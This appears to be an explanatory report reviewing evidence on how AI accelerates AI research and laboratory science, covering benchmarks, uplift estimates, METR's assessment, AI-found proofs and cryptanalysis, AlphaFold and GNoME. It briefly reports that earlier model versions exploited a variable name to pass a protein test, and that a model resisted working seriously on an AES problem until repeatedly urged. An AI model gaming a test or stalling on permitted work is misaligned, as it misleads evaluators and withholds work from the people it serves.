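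The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the points, though Astra typically took 5 minutes per decision and Opus took 35. The agents were much better at understanding old experiments than at choosing new ones. They met 47% of the points about identifying what something was, but 21% of those that involved choosing, committing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 points about which experiment should come first.

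Reilly and colleagues then tested whether the tasks were unreasonable. For each of five key decisions that every agent had got wrong, they gave GPT-6 Astra a one-sentence hint pointing to evidence it already had, and it got all five right. In one case, a compound that killed cells had also set off an unusually strong early signal inside them, and nobody had tested whether the signal caused the deaths. Four of the five agents had designed the right experiment but ranked it second. A hint to rank first whichever experiment could distinguish causation from correlation raised Astra's score on the task from 20% to 75%.

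The hints added no biology, so in these five cases the model seems to have had the knowledge but failed to use it. That is encouraging, because training a model to use its knowledge may be easier than supplying knowledge that nobody has written down. However, the people who wrote the hints knew the answers. Much of an experienced scientist's work is picking out the one fact that matters from many records, and the hints did that for the model.

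The headline figure is also less reliable than it appears. Each agent attempted each task only once. While building the test, Reilly and colleagues reworked any task that an AI system could pass trivially, which lowers the scores. Gamow Labs offers to produce tasks like these for AI developers, so it benefits if agents appear to need them. An answer counts as correct when it matches the laboratory's choice, but that choice may not have been the best one, and other experienced biologists given the same records might quite often have chosen differently.

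Even so, other evidence suggests that the weakness is real. Experts who tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on biology told Anthropic that it was very good at summarising research but rarely produced new ideas, and that it kept returning to the same design however they prompted it. It also wrote experimental plans that ignored limits it had been given, such as a small laboratory or staff.

### Predicting what an experiment will show

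Even an AI that chooses experiments poorly could save laboratory time if it could predict their results. OpenAI tested this with unpublished measurements of 411 variants of a well-studied human protein, each with one building block changed. It gave GPT-6 Astra the results for about half of the variants and asked it to predict the rest. The predictions scored 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. OpenAI had set 0.60 as the level that would suggest a major advance, partly on the advice of 14 outside experts.

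A score of 0.40 could help a laboratory decide which variants to test first, but it would not justify skipping the tests. On a harder problem, the model had to find the one protein in each group of five very similar candidates that would bind to a target. It got none right, while random guessing would get 20% right. Standard prediction software had rated all five candidates highly, so the problem tested cases where existing tools fail. OpenAI has since retired the test, partly because some earlier versions of the model had inferred from a variable name that only one candidate was correct.

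Results were much better on written questions about laboratory technique. Biologists described procedures they had used themselves, introduced a mistake into each, and asked what had gone wrong. GPT-6 Astra answered 48% correctly. Twelve scientists with doctorates took the same test, and a score of 36% was enough to place in their top fifth. The model's advantage is surprising because the questions covered practical knowledge that usually isn't published. However, the model was diagnosing mistakes from a clear description, whereas someone in a laboratory first has to notice that the procedure went wrong and work out what they did differently.

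### AI help at the bench

The best test of whether AI helps people with physical laboratory work is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models, and gave them eight weeks to attempt a set of biology tasks in a laboratory.

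AI made no clear difference. In the group with AI, 5.2% of people completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. That is about four people against five, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

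The models were from mid-2025 and are now well behind the best. Novices are also an unusual group for studying how fast science will move, because their main problem is a lack of practice. Professionals who already have the manual skills might gain more from good advice, or might already know most of it.

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a 2024 paper by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), provides no evidence that AI speeds up laboratory science. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or research, and asked for its withdrawal. The paper described a large American company that had introduced an AI tool to more than 1,000 materials scientists in random order, and claimed that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. For a few months, these results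 appeared to give economists much stronger evidence about professionals, including direct evidence from a laboratory science. Any forecast that relies on these figures needs another source.

### Whether the two sets of tests are comparable

GPT-6 Astra scored 78% on OpenAI's research bugs and 41% on LabBench in the same month. The two tests differ in almost every respect, not only in subject, so the gap between the scores is not a reliable measure of how much better AI is at machine learning than at biology.

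| Test | Time | Human comparison | What counts as success | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 2 to 32 hours | Experts who did the same tasks | A measured improvement in a program or model | None |
| PostTrainBench | 10 hours | Models trained by their developers with far more computing power | The trained model's test score | None |
| OpenAI's research bugs | Hours to days for the people who fixed them | Researchers who had already solved each one | Finding and resolving the bug | None |
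| LabBench | About 5 to 35 minutes for the AI | The laboratory's own decision | Agreement with the laboratory on 20 to 22 points | Done earlier, by the laboratory |
| Novice trial | 8 weeks | Novices without AI | Completing the tasks | All of it |

A bug has a definite cause, and OpenAI chose bugs that people had managed to fix, whereas a decision about the next experiment may have several reasonable answers. Scorers must therefore decide which points to list in the marking scheme. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* describes another biology test of this kind, in which experts' marking schemes also cover justification, caveats and even formatting. Good scientists may also be unable to get a perfect score on such a test.

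The most important difference is that agents on machine-learning tasks can try things. The agent that misjudged its training time saw the failure and corrected it. An agent on LabBench must answer without running anything, which may explain part of its lower score. A fairer comparison would give agents the records of a half-finished machine-learning project and ask them to choose the next run without starting it. They might do badly at that too, since *TrainExplorer* found that they rarely abandon their first method. But Chan and colleagues cite research in which, in some situations, AI was better than experts at predicting which AI research ideas would work.

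One biology test closely resembles the machine-learning ones. Anthropic runs it with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. A model gets a small set of measurements on RNA, a molecule related to DNA, and has about two hours to predict the measurements for other sequences and design better ones. Dyno has given the same task to 57 specialists since 2018, with two to three hours each. Claude Mythos 5.1 outscored 90% of them at prediction and 75% at design, and one of its eight attempts at prediction beat the best human score. So AI does about as well on biology as on many machine-learning tasks when the biology comes as data on a computer, with a clear score and a few hours to work.

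This suggests that the subject matters less than whether the AI can test its ideas quickly. Models already seem to know a lot of biology but are poor at deciding what to try next, so the tests only partly fit Cunningham and colleagues' split between narrow and broad capabilities. Poor decisions matter more in a laboratory, where an agent can't quickly try again.

Researchers could compare AI agents with experienced scientists directly by having both choose experiments for the same laboratory, with the same budget, and counting how many rounds each needed to reach a result. This used to be impractical because each round took so much human labour. But Scientific American reports that one AI-driven laboratory ran more than 36,000 tests in two months, which would be enough to repeat the comparison many times.

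## Records from AI companies and reports from working scientists

AI companies have begun to publish months-long records of how their own researchers use AI, and scientists in other fields have answered surveys about how it affects their work. These sources cover real research, including much of the waiting that controlled tests leave out. But most of their figures measure activity, such as lines of code or hours saved, and more activity doesn't always bring more progress.

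### More code and more delegated work

In May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The typical engineer's daily output had hardly changed in the company's first four years.

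Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, tracks how much of the research AI does as well as how much code it writes. According to Yang Chen of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, Claude "led" about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means people gave high-level instructions and supervised while Claude did most of the work. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

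The rise from 1% to 26% in six months is very fast, but it doesn't measure how much research sped up. If AI had taken over 26% of the original work completely and helped with nothing else, research would be only 1.35 times faster, by Amdahl's law. The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, because some of what AI leads is work that nobody would have done without it.

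In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that people had kept putting off, so it was probably worth much less to the company than four years of its most useful engineering.

Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, tried to work out how much extra research the eightfold increase in code represents. His simplest model is:

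U = M^b

U is the uplift in a researcher's total output, M is the factor by which the amount of code has grown, and b is the share of working time that researchers spent coding before AI. In the model, Kwa assumes that AI helps only with coding and that b was about one half, which makes U the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

The estimated rise in researchers' total output barely depends on how easily extra code can make up for a lack of other work, such as planning and interpreting results. If it can't do so easily (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), researchers would shift most of their coding time to other work. To still produce eight times the code, they would need AI to make them 23 times faster at coding, and their total output would rise 2.75-fold. If code substitutes more easily (an elasticity of 3), they would spend nearly all their time coding, so AI would need to make them only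 about four times faster at it, and their total output would rise 3.1-fold.

The quality of the code matters more. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers wrote roughly 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa calculates that if Claude's code is 1.8 times as long as a person's, and AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the uplift falls to about 2. Researchers may also build tools they barely need, or write more code because it has become fun. His final estimate is about 2.5.

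Anthropic's staff gave a higher figure. In March 2026 the company polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Cunningham and colleagues based their estimate of 9% a point on this figure. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and founders, between February and April. By their median estimates, AI made them three times faster but raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question about value. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard. The gain in speed is large because the dashboard would have taken far longer to build by hand, but the project had little need for it.

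Anthropic's poll and METR's survey don't directly contradict each other, because Anthropic's staff had one of the best models in the world before most other people did, and the company asked them about output rather than value. Both figures could be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the finished work of two, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

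METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group. They know how badly the programmers in the 2025 trial misjudged AI's effect, and METR leans towards thinking that this made their answers more accurate. METR had already warned, in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and broad questions.

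### From faster researchers to faster progress

Even if these estimates of uplift are right, AI progress would speed up by less, because research also needs compute. Kwa uses a formula proposed by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to

(researchers' output)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

With compute fixed, a fourfold uplift makes progress 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. Doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 3.5.

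The AI safety organisation Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that doubling the speed of progress would take about a fivefold uplift. Anthropic estimated that it would take about a fortyfold uplift, roughly ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research is very sceptical of that estimate, and thinks a fortyfold uplift would much more than double the speed of progress.

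The table shows what each view implies, assuming that progress always rises with a fixed power of researchers' output, as in Greenblatt's formula.

| Uplift in researchers' output | Progress if doubling it takes a 3.5-fold uplift | If it takes 5-fold | If it takes 40-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times (top of the range in METR's survey) | 1.5 times | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 2.5 times (Kwa) | 1.7 times | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
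| 4 times (Anthropic's staff) | 2.1 times | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |

The disagreement about compute matters as much as the disagreement about uplift. Someone who believes Anthropic's staff about their uplift but accepts the company's estimate of the uplift needed would expect less acceleration than someone who accepts only a twofold uplift and uses Greenblatt's formula.

Anthropic's public estimates of its overall acceleration from AI have risen during 2026. In April it said AI's contribution was "well short of" a sustained doubling of progress, and that the gains were mostly in engineering, not in research judgement. In August it said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Markus Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less definite in the private version of the August document, where its central estimate was just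 below two and it considered a factor above two plausible.

METR then tried to measure progress more directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen people, examined internal data, and published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were nearer 1.3 or 3.

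The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement.

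This is better evidence than a count of code, because a company can't raise its models' scores simply by writing more code. But the estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, and headlines leave out that limit. The news agency AP (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The controlled tests suggest that AI does best on well-specified tasks, so progress on less clearly defined work may have been slower.

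METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic, and that other changes there caused the rest. That would make AI's own contribution a speed-up of about 1.7 or 1.8 times, which is close to what Greenblatt's formula gives for an uplift of 2.5 to 3. The agreement is encouraging but not strong confirmation, since both numbers involve a lot of judgement. Outsiders also can't fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers.

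### Where AI research now stalls

Faster coding has moved the delays at AI companies to other steps. At Anthropic, people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. Staff also come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. Some of these steps can also be automated. Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change to its code, and found that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai failures.

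Judgement is harder to delegate to AI. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone wrong, and had various models propose a next step based only on the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time. For the best model from November 2025, the figure was 51%. This sample favoured the models, because Anthropic chose the moments for the researcher's mistakes. On 127 others, where the researcher had made a good choice, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time.

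OpenAI's researchers also still have to steer their agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Only a tiny share of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

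The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. Experiment counts are a closer measure of research progress than lines of code, and a rise would be expected if agents were removing delays in setting up and fixing experiments. Fewer researchers were asking colleagues for technical help, and one team had stopped holding help sessions because attendance had fallen. But OpenAI's supply of compute had also grown a lot, so the record doesn't show how many of the extra experiments were due to AI.

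AI agents also use compute. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and the heaviest-using tenth were each using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that is at least $150,000 for the median researcher and $1.75 million for each of the heaviest users. OpenAI's actual cost is presumably lower, but if its stock of chips is fixed, running more agents leaves less compute for testing their ideas.

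OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other delays shrink. An episode in August gives some support to this. New security rules restricted where researchers could run the company's Astra model, and in the following week the computing power assigned to training models of that class fell by 59%. Researchers quickly moved most of the freed chips to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. If the company had been short of ideas or people instead of chips, more of those chips would probably have stayed idle. But keeping chips in use doesn't show that the work was valuable, and researchers may have earlier judged the replacement experiments less important.

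Spending supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 implies that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments and other development work, not to final training runs. A company wouldn't spend so much on experiments unless it thought they were very valuable. But the estimate dates from before agents did much of the coding, and a large share of spending doesn't prove that a shortage of compute is holding research back.

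Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in AI's capabilities. He also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true if researchers need many experiments to find better algorithms, since experiments use compute. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less compute to train than outsiders had assumed, which is consistent with Anthropic making much of its progress through experiments instead of ever-larger training runs.

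There is also a dispute about whether METR gave AI too much credit for Anthropic's acceleration. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article written by an AI model, summarises the argument. If AI makes researchers twice as productive, testing becomes the bottleneck, so a sensible company also doubles its research compute. Progress then doubles under Greenblatt's formula, but 45% of the gain is attributed to the extra chips. Dividing METR's 80% in the same way attributes 44% to AI itself and 36% to compute.

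The argument assumes that a company can keep buying chips at the same price. If each additional chip costs more, the company buys fewer and AI accounts for more of the acceleration. The two sides are also partly answering different questions. AI may well have caused 80% of the acceleration if it also gave Anthropic a reason to buy more chips. But a software intelligence explosion would have to happen without the extra chips, so the lower figure is more useful for judging whether one could occur.

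By the same account, METR expected no serious shortage of experimental compute at Anthropic over the next twelve months. This doesn't show that compute is unimportant, because Anthropic can buy more of it. Kwa estimates that compute is tripling every year. By Greenblatt's formula, that would make research about 1.6 times as fast each year, even without help from AI.

### Scientists with more hypotheses than experiments

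The best comparable evidence from other fields is a survey of more than 600 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average and that they put most of this time back into research (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026, *AI in Science: Early Insights*).

Saving seven hours in a 40-hour week means doing the same work in 33 hours, or about 1.2 times as fast. That is well below the threefold speedup that technical workers reported to METR, which fits the expectation that AI would help AI research and programming first. However, people might answer the two questions differently even if AI helped them equally. Somebody who now does three weeks' work in one has in a sense saved 80 hours, but few people would give that answer when asked about a single week. Scientists who spend much of their time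 at the bench also have fewer hours for AI to save.

The survey is more informative about where the work slows down. AI speeds up some tasks, especially calculation and other computer work, which shifts the delays to physical experiments and checking results. The scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and said they spent substantial time verifying AI output.

If AI speeds up thinking but not experiments, a backlog of untested hypotheses should build up. Suppose a laboratory used to come up with ten hypotheses a month and test all ten. With AI's help it comes up with twelve, but it still has the equipment and staff to test only ten. After a year, 24 hypotheses are waiting, and the laboratory has tested as many as it would have without AI. If better AI raised the number of new hypotheses to 20 a month, the backlog would grow five times as fast, but the laboratory would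 still test only ten a month.

The laboratory can still benefit if it gets better at choosing which hypotheses to test. The best ten out of twenty should be more promising than ten that it would have tested anyway. But choosing them takes the kind of judgement that agents lacked on LabBench. Codreanu and colleagues also found a tendency towards safer questions. If researchers use AI to pick hypotheses that are likely to succeed, more of their experiments may work, but they may learn less from each one.

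A chemist who trusts a wrong suggestion from AI may order materials and spend weeks on a synthesis before noticing the mistake. Checking suggestions takes time in both AI research and laboratory science, but laboratory scientists have more reason to do it before acting, and the checking uses up some of the time that AI saves.

The survey probably overstates the average benefit to scientists. People who already like AI may be more willing to answer questions about it, and nearly half of those surveyed said they used it every day. The scientists also estimated their own time savings, with no comparison group, so they could be wrong in the same way as the programmers in METR's first trial. Reports of a backlog are less prone to this error because scientists can count untested hypotheses, whereas they have to guess how long their work would have taken without AI.

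Anthropic's staff also have more ideas than they can pursue. AI research and laboratory science differ mainly in how quickly they can clear such a backlog. An AI company can use AI to review code and can buy more chips, and the total supply of chips is growing fast. A biology laboratory can't add instruments, animals and trained people as easily.

### What the figures count and who reports them

A fairer comparison between the two fields would count *validated results*, or findings that have passed an adequate test. A validated result might be a new training method that still helps when a company uses it on a leading model, or a biological effect that a second laboratory has reproduced. None of the main figures counts such results, and each could rise even if the number of validated results did not.

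| Figure | Reported by | How it could rise without more validated results |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times as much code per engineer | Anthropic | Wordier code, or tools that researchers barely need |
| 26% of AI research led by AI | Anthropic | AI takes on easy work that people would have skipped |
| 4 times the output | Anthropic's research staff | Staff overestimate how much AI helps them |
| Record number of experiments per researcher | OpenAI | More compute, or experiments that teach less |
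| Models improving about 2 times as fast | METR, with Anthropic's data | Models get better at tests but not at real work |
| Nearly 7 hours saved a week | Scientists surveyed by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech | The saved time produces hypotheses that nobody tests |

METR's figure comes closest, because a new training method has to work before it can raise a model's score. The survey of scientists has no similar check on whether the work succeeded.

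An experiment that Anthropic described in June shows how far activity and validated results can differ even in AI research. The company gave a team of agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent a week on the problem and closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents designed their own experiments and closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. But the method didn't transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells, so as a validated result it was at best a partial success.

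The companies that publish these figures stand to benefit from them. Beatrice Nolan (2026) of Fortune notes that Anthropic released its June figures while preparing to sell shares to the public, at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. Investors may pay more for a company whose products seem to be speeding up its own research. OpenAI publicly set a goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026, then announced that it had succeeded, based on its own measurements.

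Anthropic also has a reason to keep its estimates low. It treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a warning threshold for its safety policy, so reaching the threshold could bring extra obligations and public pressure. It isn't clear whether these incentives raise or lower the published numbers overall. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR took no money from Anthropic for the assessment, though it accepted free use of Claude and let the company redact confidential material.

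Google sells AI to scientists and would benefit from evidence that it saves them time. The less flattering findings of its survey, such as the backlog and the time spent on checking, are therefore more credible than the reported saving of seven hours. Both Google and Anthropic report that work is piling up at steps their models can't yet do well, and a company would not invent that to promote its products.

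Even a count of validated results would not yet show whether AI is speeding up the longest laboratory studies. METR could detect a change in Anthropic's progress after a year, but a biologist who used AI to plan a three-year study in early 2026 won't have results until 2029, and another laboratory may then need years to reproduce them.

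## Discoveries made mainly by computation

A biologist may wait years to learn whether an idea is right, but a mathematician may know within a day whether a new proof is correct. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports that Mihai Codreanu, a lead author of Google's survey of scientists, gives a similar explanation for AI's uneven effect on science. A proof can be checked against formal rules, whereas checking a prediction about a protein's function requires making the protein and testing it in a living system. In the survey, 46% of the scientists who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

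The record only partly supports the idea that the cost of checking explains which fields moved first. If it did, AI should have made its largest discoveries where checking is cheap and stalled where it is expensive, but one of its earliest big successes was in a field where checking is very expensive.

### Proofs and broken codes

In October 2026, AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had used since 1999 to argue that many problems are hard. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, a puzzle with n variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to decide whether any choice of values meets every condition. Trying every choice takes up to 2^n attempts, which for 100 variables is more than 10^30. Researchers knew of faster methods, but according to the hypothesis,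 every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed number c above zero.

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving out a much smaller factor, it is

2^(k · n · log log n / √(log n))

where k is a constant. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the algorithm eventually needs fewer steps than 2^(cn), however small c is. But the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is still one half when n is 2^256, a number with 78 digits. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that on any puzzle small enough to fit in a computer's memory, the algorithm simply tries every choice.

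Nobody can therefore confirm the result by running the algorithm and timing it. The evidence from each company is a proof, which it also wrote in Lean so that a computer could check it. An internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) on 16 October with no human input. Anthropic published the paper eleven days later, and part of that time went into making the argument readable.

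Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement typed into it, but that statement may not be the theorem the person meant, as Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) points out. Szeider checked the statement for OpenAI's proof within a day of its release and found it correct, though for a slightly weaker bound than the paper's. Two other researchers had posted simpler proofs by 28 October, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described another a month later.

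OpenAI's best-known proof went through the same process. In September, about 10,000 of its agents spent 88 hours proving that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time even when the fluid starts out smooth. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took only 17 more hours. These figures come from The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

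Cryptography allows a closer test of Codreanu's explanation, because the same model made several discoveries there that differed mainly in how hard they were to check. One was an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital messages that is meant to be safe even from quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an unexploited symmetry in the mathematics behind HAWK. For the smallest keys, using this symmetry cuts the work needed to recover a secret key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger keys remain impractical to break.

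Finding, developing and checking this attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The check was quick because the model wrote a program for the whole attack, which people could run to see whether it recovered the key. HAWK's designers helped to verify the result, according to The Hacker News (2026). *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that they then withdrew the scheme.

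Mythos Preview also made the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher, 200 to 800 times faster. The attack works on seven of the cipher's ten rounds of scrambling, and nobody can run it because the target would have to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages. The model found the attack in about a week, but two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was right. They weren't cryptographers and had to learn the subject as they went, so experts might have been quicker. Anthropic is already much more confident in a newer attack on a weakened version of another cipher, LEA, because that attack runs on a desktop computer in under an hour.

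The model took days to discover the AES attack, as it did for the HAWK attack. Because the AES attack was hard to check, people had to wait longer before they could trust it, but this difficulty had much less effect on how quickly the model found it. Laboratories have a similar problem with their backlog of untested hypotheses.

Mathematicians may face it too. On 6 October OpenAI released 712 papers at once, and Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) mentions complaints that they were badly written. If each took two people a month to check, as the AES attack did, one person would need almost 120 years to check them all. Lean makes checking far more manageable, but not every paper came with a Lean proof. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow explains that a step too obvious to mention on paper, such as the claim that a computer can do a simple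 calculation reasonably fast, can be very complicated to write in Lean. He was writing about one of the missing proofs, which OpenAI posted in Lean before he published his explanation.

A proof can be correct even if hardly anybody understands it. The website that hosts Anthropic's 3-SAT paper says people understand "some parts" of it. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's own manuscripts as "raw research data", and OpenAI has asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. Understanding matters most to researchers who want to use the method elsewhere. Someone who only needs to know whether the hypothesis is true can rely on the computer's check.

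When results are easy to check, it also takes less effort to try ideas that experts consider hopeless. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggests in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that people had made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. Similar assumptions can hold back AI models too. Mythos Preview at first treated improvement on AES as impossible and would not work on it seriously, and a researcher had to tell it several times to keep looking for something new.

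### AlphaFold and fifty years of measurements

AlphaFold, developed by Google DeepMind, doesn't fit the simple version of this explanation. It had its great success in 2020, six years before the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, even though a single check in its field could take a laboratory months or years.

AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids, the units that make up its chain. It compares the sequence with related ones from other species. If two amino acids tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. AlphaFold uses many clues of this kind to predict the position of each atom, and gives each part of the structure a score that estimates how accurate the prediction is.

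AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures from about 170,000 examples that scientists had measured, mostly by firing X-rays at protein crystals, and deposited since 1971 in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive's managers estimate that redoing one structure would cost around $100,000, so replacing AlphaFold's training examples would cost about $17 billion. DeepMind could check its predictions at little cost because other laboratories had already paid for the measurements.

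The field also had a fair and simple way of scoring predictions. Every two years, the organisers of a contest called CASP give teams the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have measured but not yet published. In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold's typical error along the protein's backbone was about the width of an atom.

By 2022, DeepMind had released more than 200 million predicted protein structures, more than any laboratory could have measured. Nobody would have done experiments to determine most of them, so the effect of prediction on the experiments that scientists do carry out is a better measure of how far the gains extend into the laboratory.

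Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues tested one such effect in 2023. X-ray measurements of a crystal leave out information that scientists need to reconstruct the structure. Getting that information used to require extra experiments or a similar protein whose structure was already known. The team used AlphaFold's predictions to supply it for 215 recently measured proteins. In 87% of cases, this gave a model with at least half of the backbone in roughly the right place. Scientists still had to grow the crystals and take the measurements, but they could often skip a difficult step afterwards.

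In 2024, the same group compared AlphaFold's predictions directly with X-ray data. Many matched very closely, but even some predictions with the highest confidence scores had parts of the protein bent or turned the wrong way. Terwilliger and colleagues concluded that scientists should treat the predictions as exceptionally useful hypotheses. The predictions are accurate enough for deciding which part of a protein to study, but can be too inaccurate for designing a molecule to fit a small pocket in its surface.

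Prediction may have led to more laboratory work. An analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, which DeepMind publicised in 2025, found that researchers who used AlphaFold submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. Some of the difference may arise because the researchers who chose to use AlphaFold were more ambitious or better funded. Still, if a good first guess makes each structure cheaper to solve, a laboratory with a fixed budget would solve more of them.

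AlphaFold did not transform the search for drugs as soon as some scientists expected. Codon's *AI for Science*, an essay from early 2023, notes that AlphaFold's structures were no better than chance for predicting how proteins interact with other molecules, such as antibiotics. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts many of these interactions directly. But knowing that a molecule fits a protein doesn't show what happens when the protein is in a cell, let alone in a patient.

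### GNoME's predicted crystals

DeepMind tried a similar approach to materials with a system called GNoME. In 2023, Amil Merchant and colleagues reported that it had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be the most promising candidates. Scientists had previously known of about 48,000 stable crystals, including ones found by calculation.

GNoME proposes new crystals, often by swapping elements in known ones, and predicts their energy. A slower physics calculation then checks the most promising, and the results go back into the training data. A crystal counts as stable if

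E(crystal) ≤ E(best alternative)

where E is energy per atom and the best alternative is the lowest-energy mixture of other known compounds that contains the same elements in the same proportions. If the crystal has more energy than that mixture, it will tend to break down into it. Over several rounds of this active learning, the share of proposed structures that passed the physics calculation rose from under 6% to over 80%, so GNoME needed about one-thirteenth as many calculations to find each stable crystal.

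GNoME saves computer time rather than laboratory time, because it learned to predict the result of a physics calculation. Merchant and colleagues found that laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures, about 0.2% of the 380,000. This suggests that the predictions are good, but it doesn't show that GNoME sped up anyone's work, since those scientists made the crystals without its help. The number that people have made because GNoME suggested them is much smaller, and depends partly on robot laboratories.

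The materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, believable and useful. Many were minor variations on known crystals. Thousands contained rare radioactive elements that no manufacturer would want to use. Cheetham and Seshadri also objected to calling the compounds "materials", a word they would reserve for compounds with some demonstrated use.

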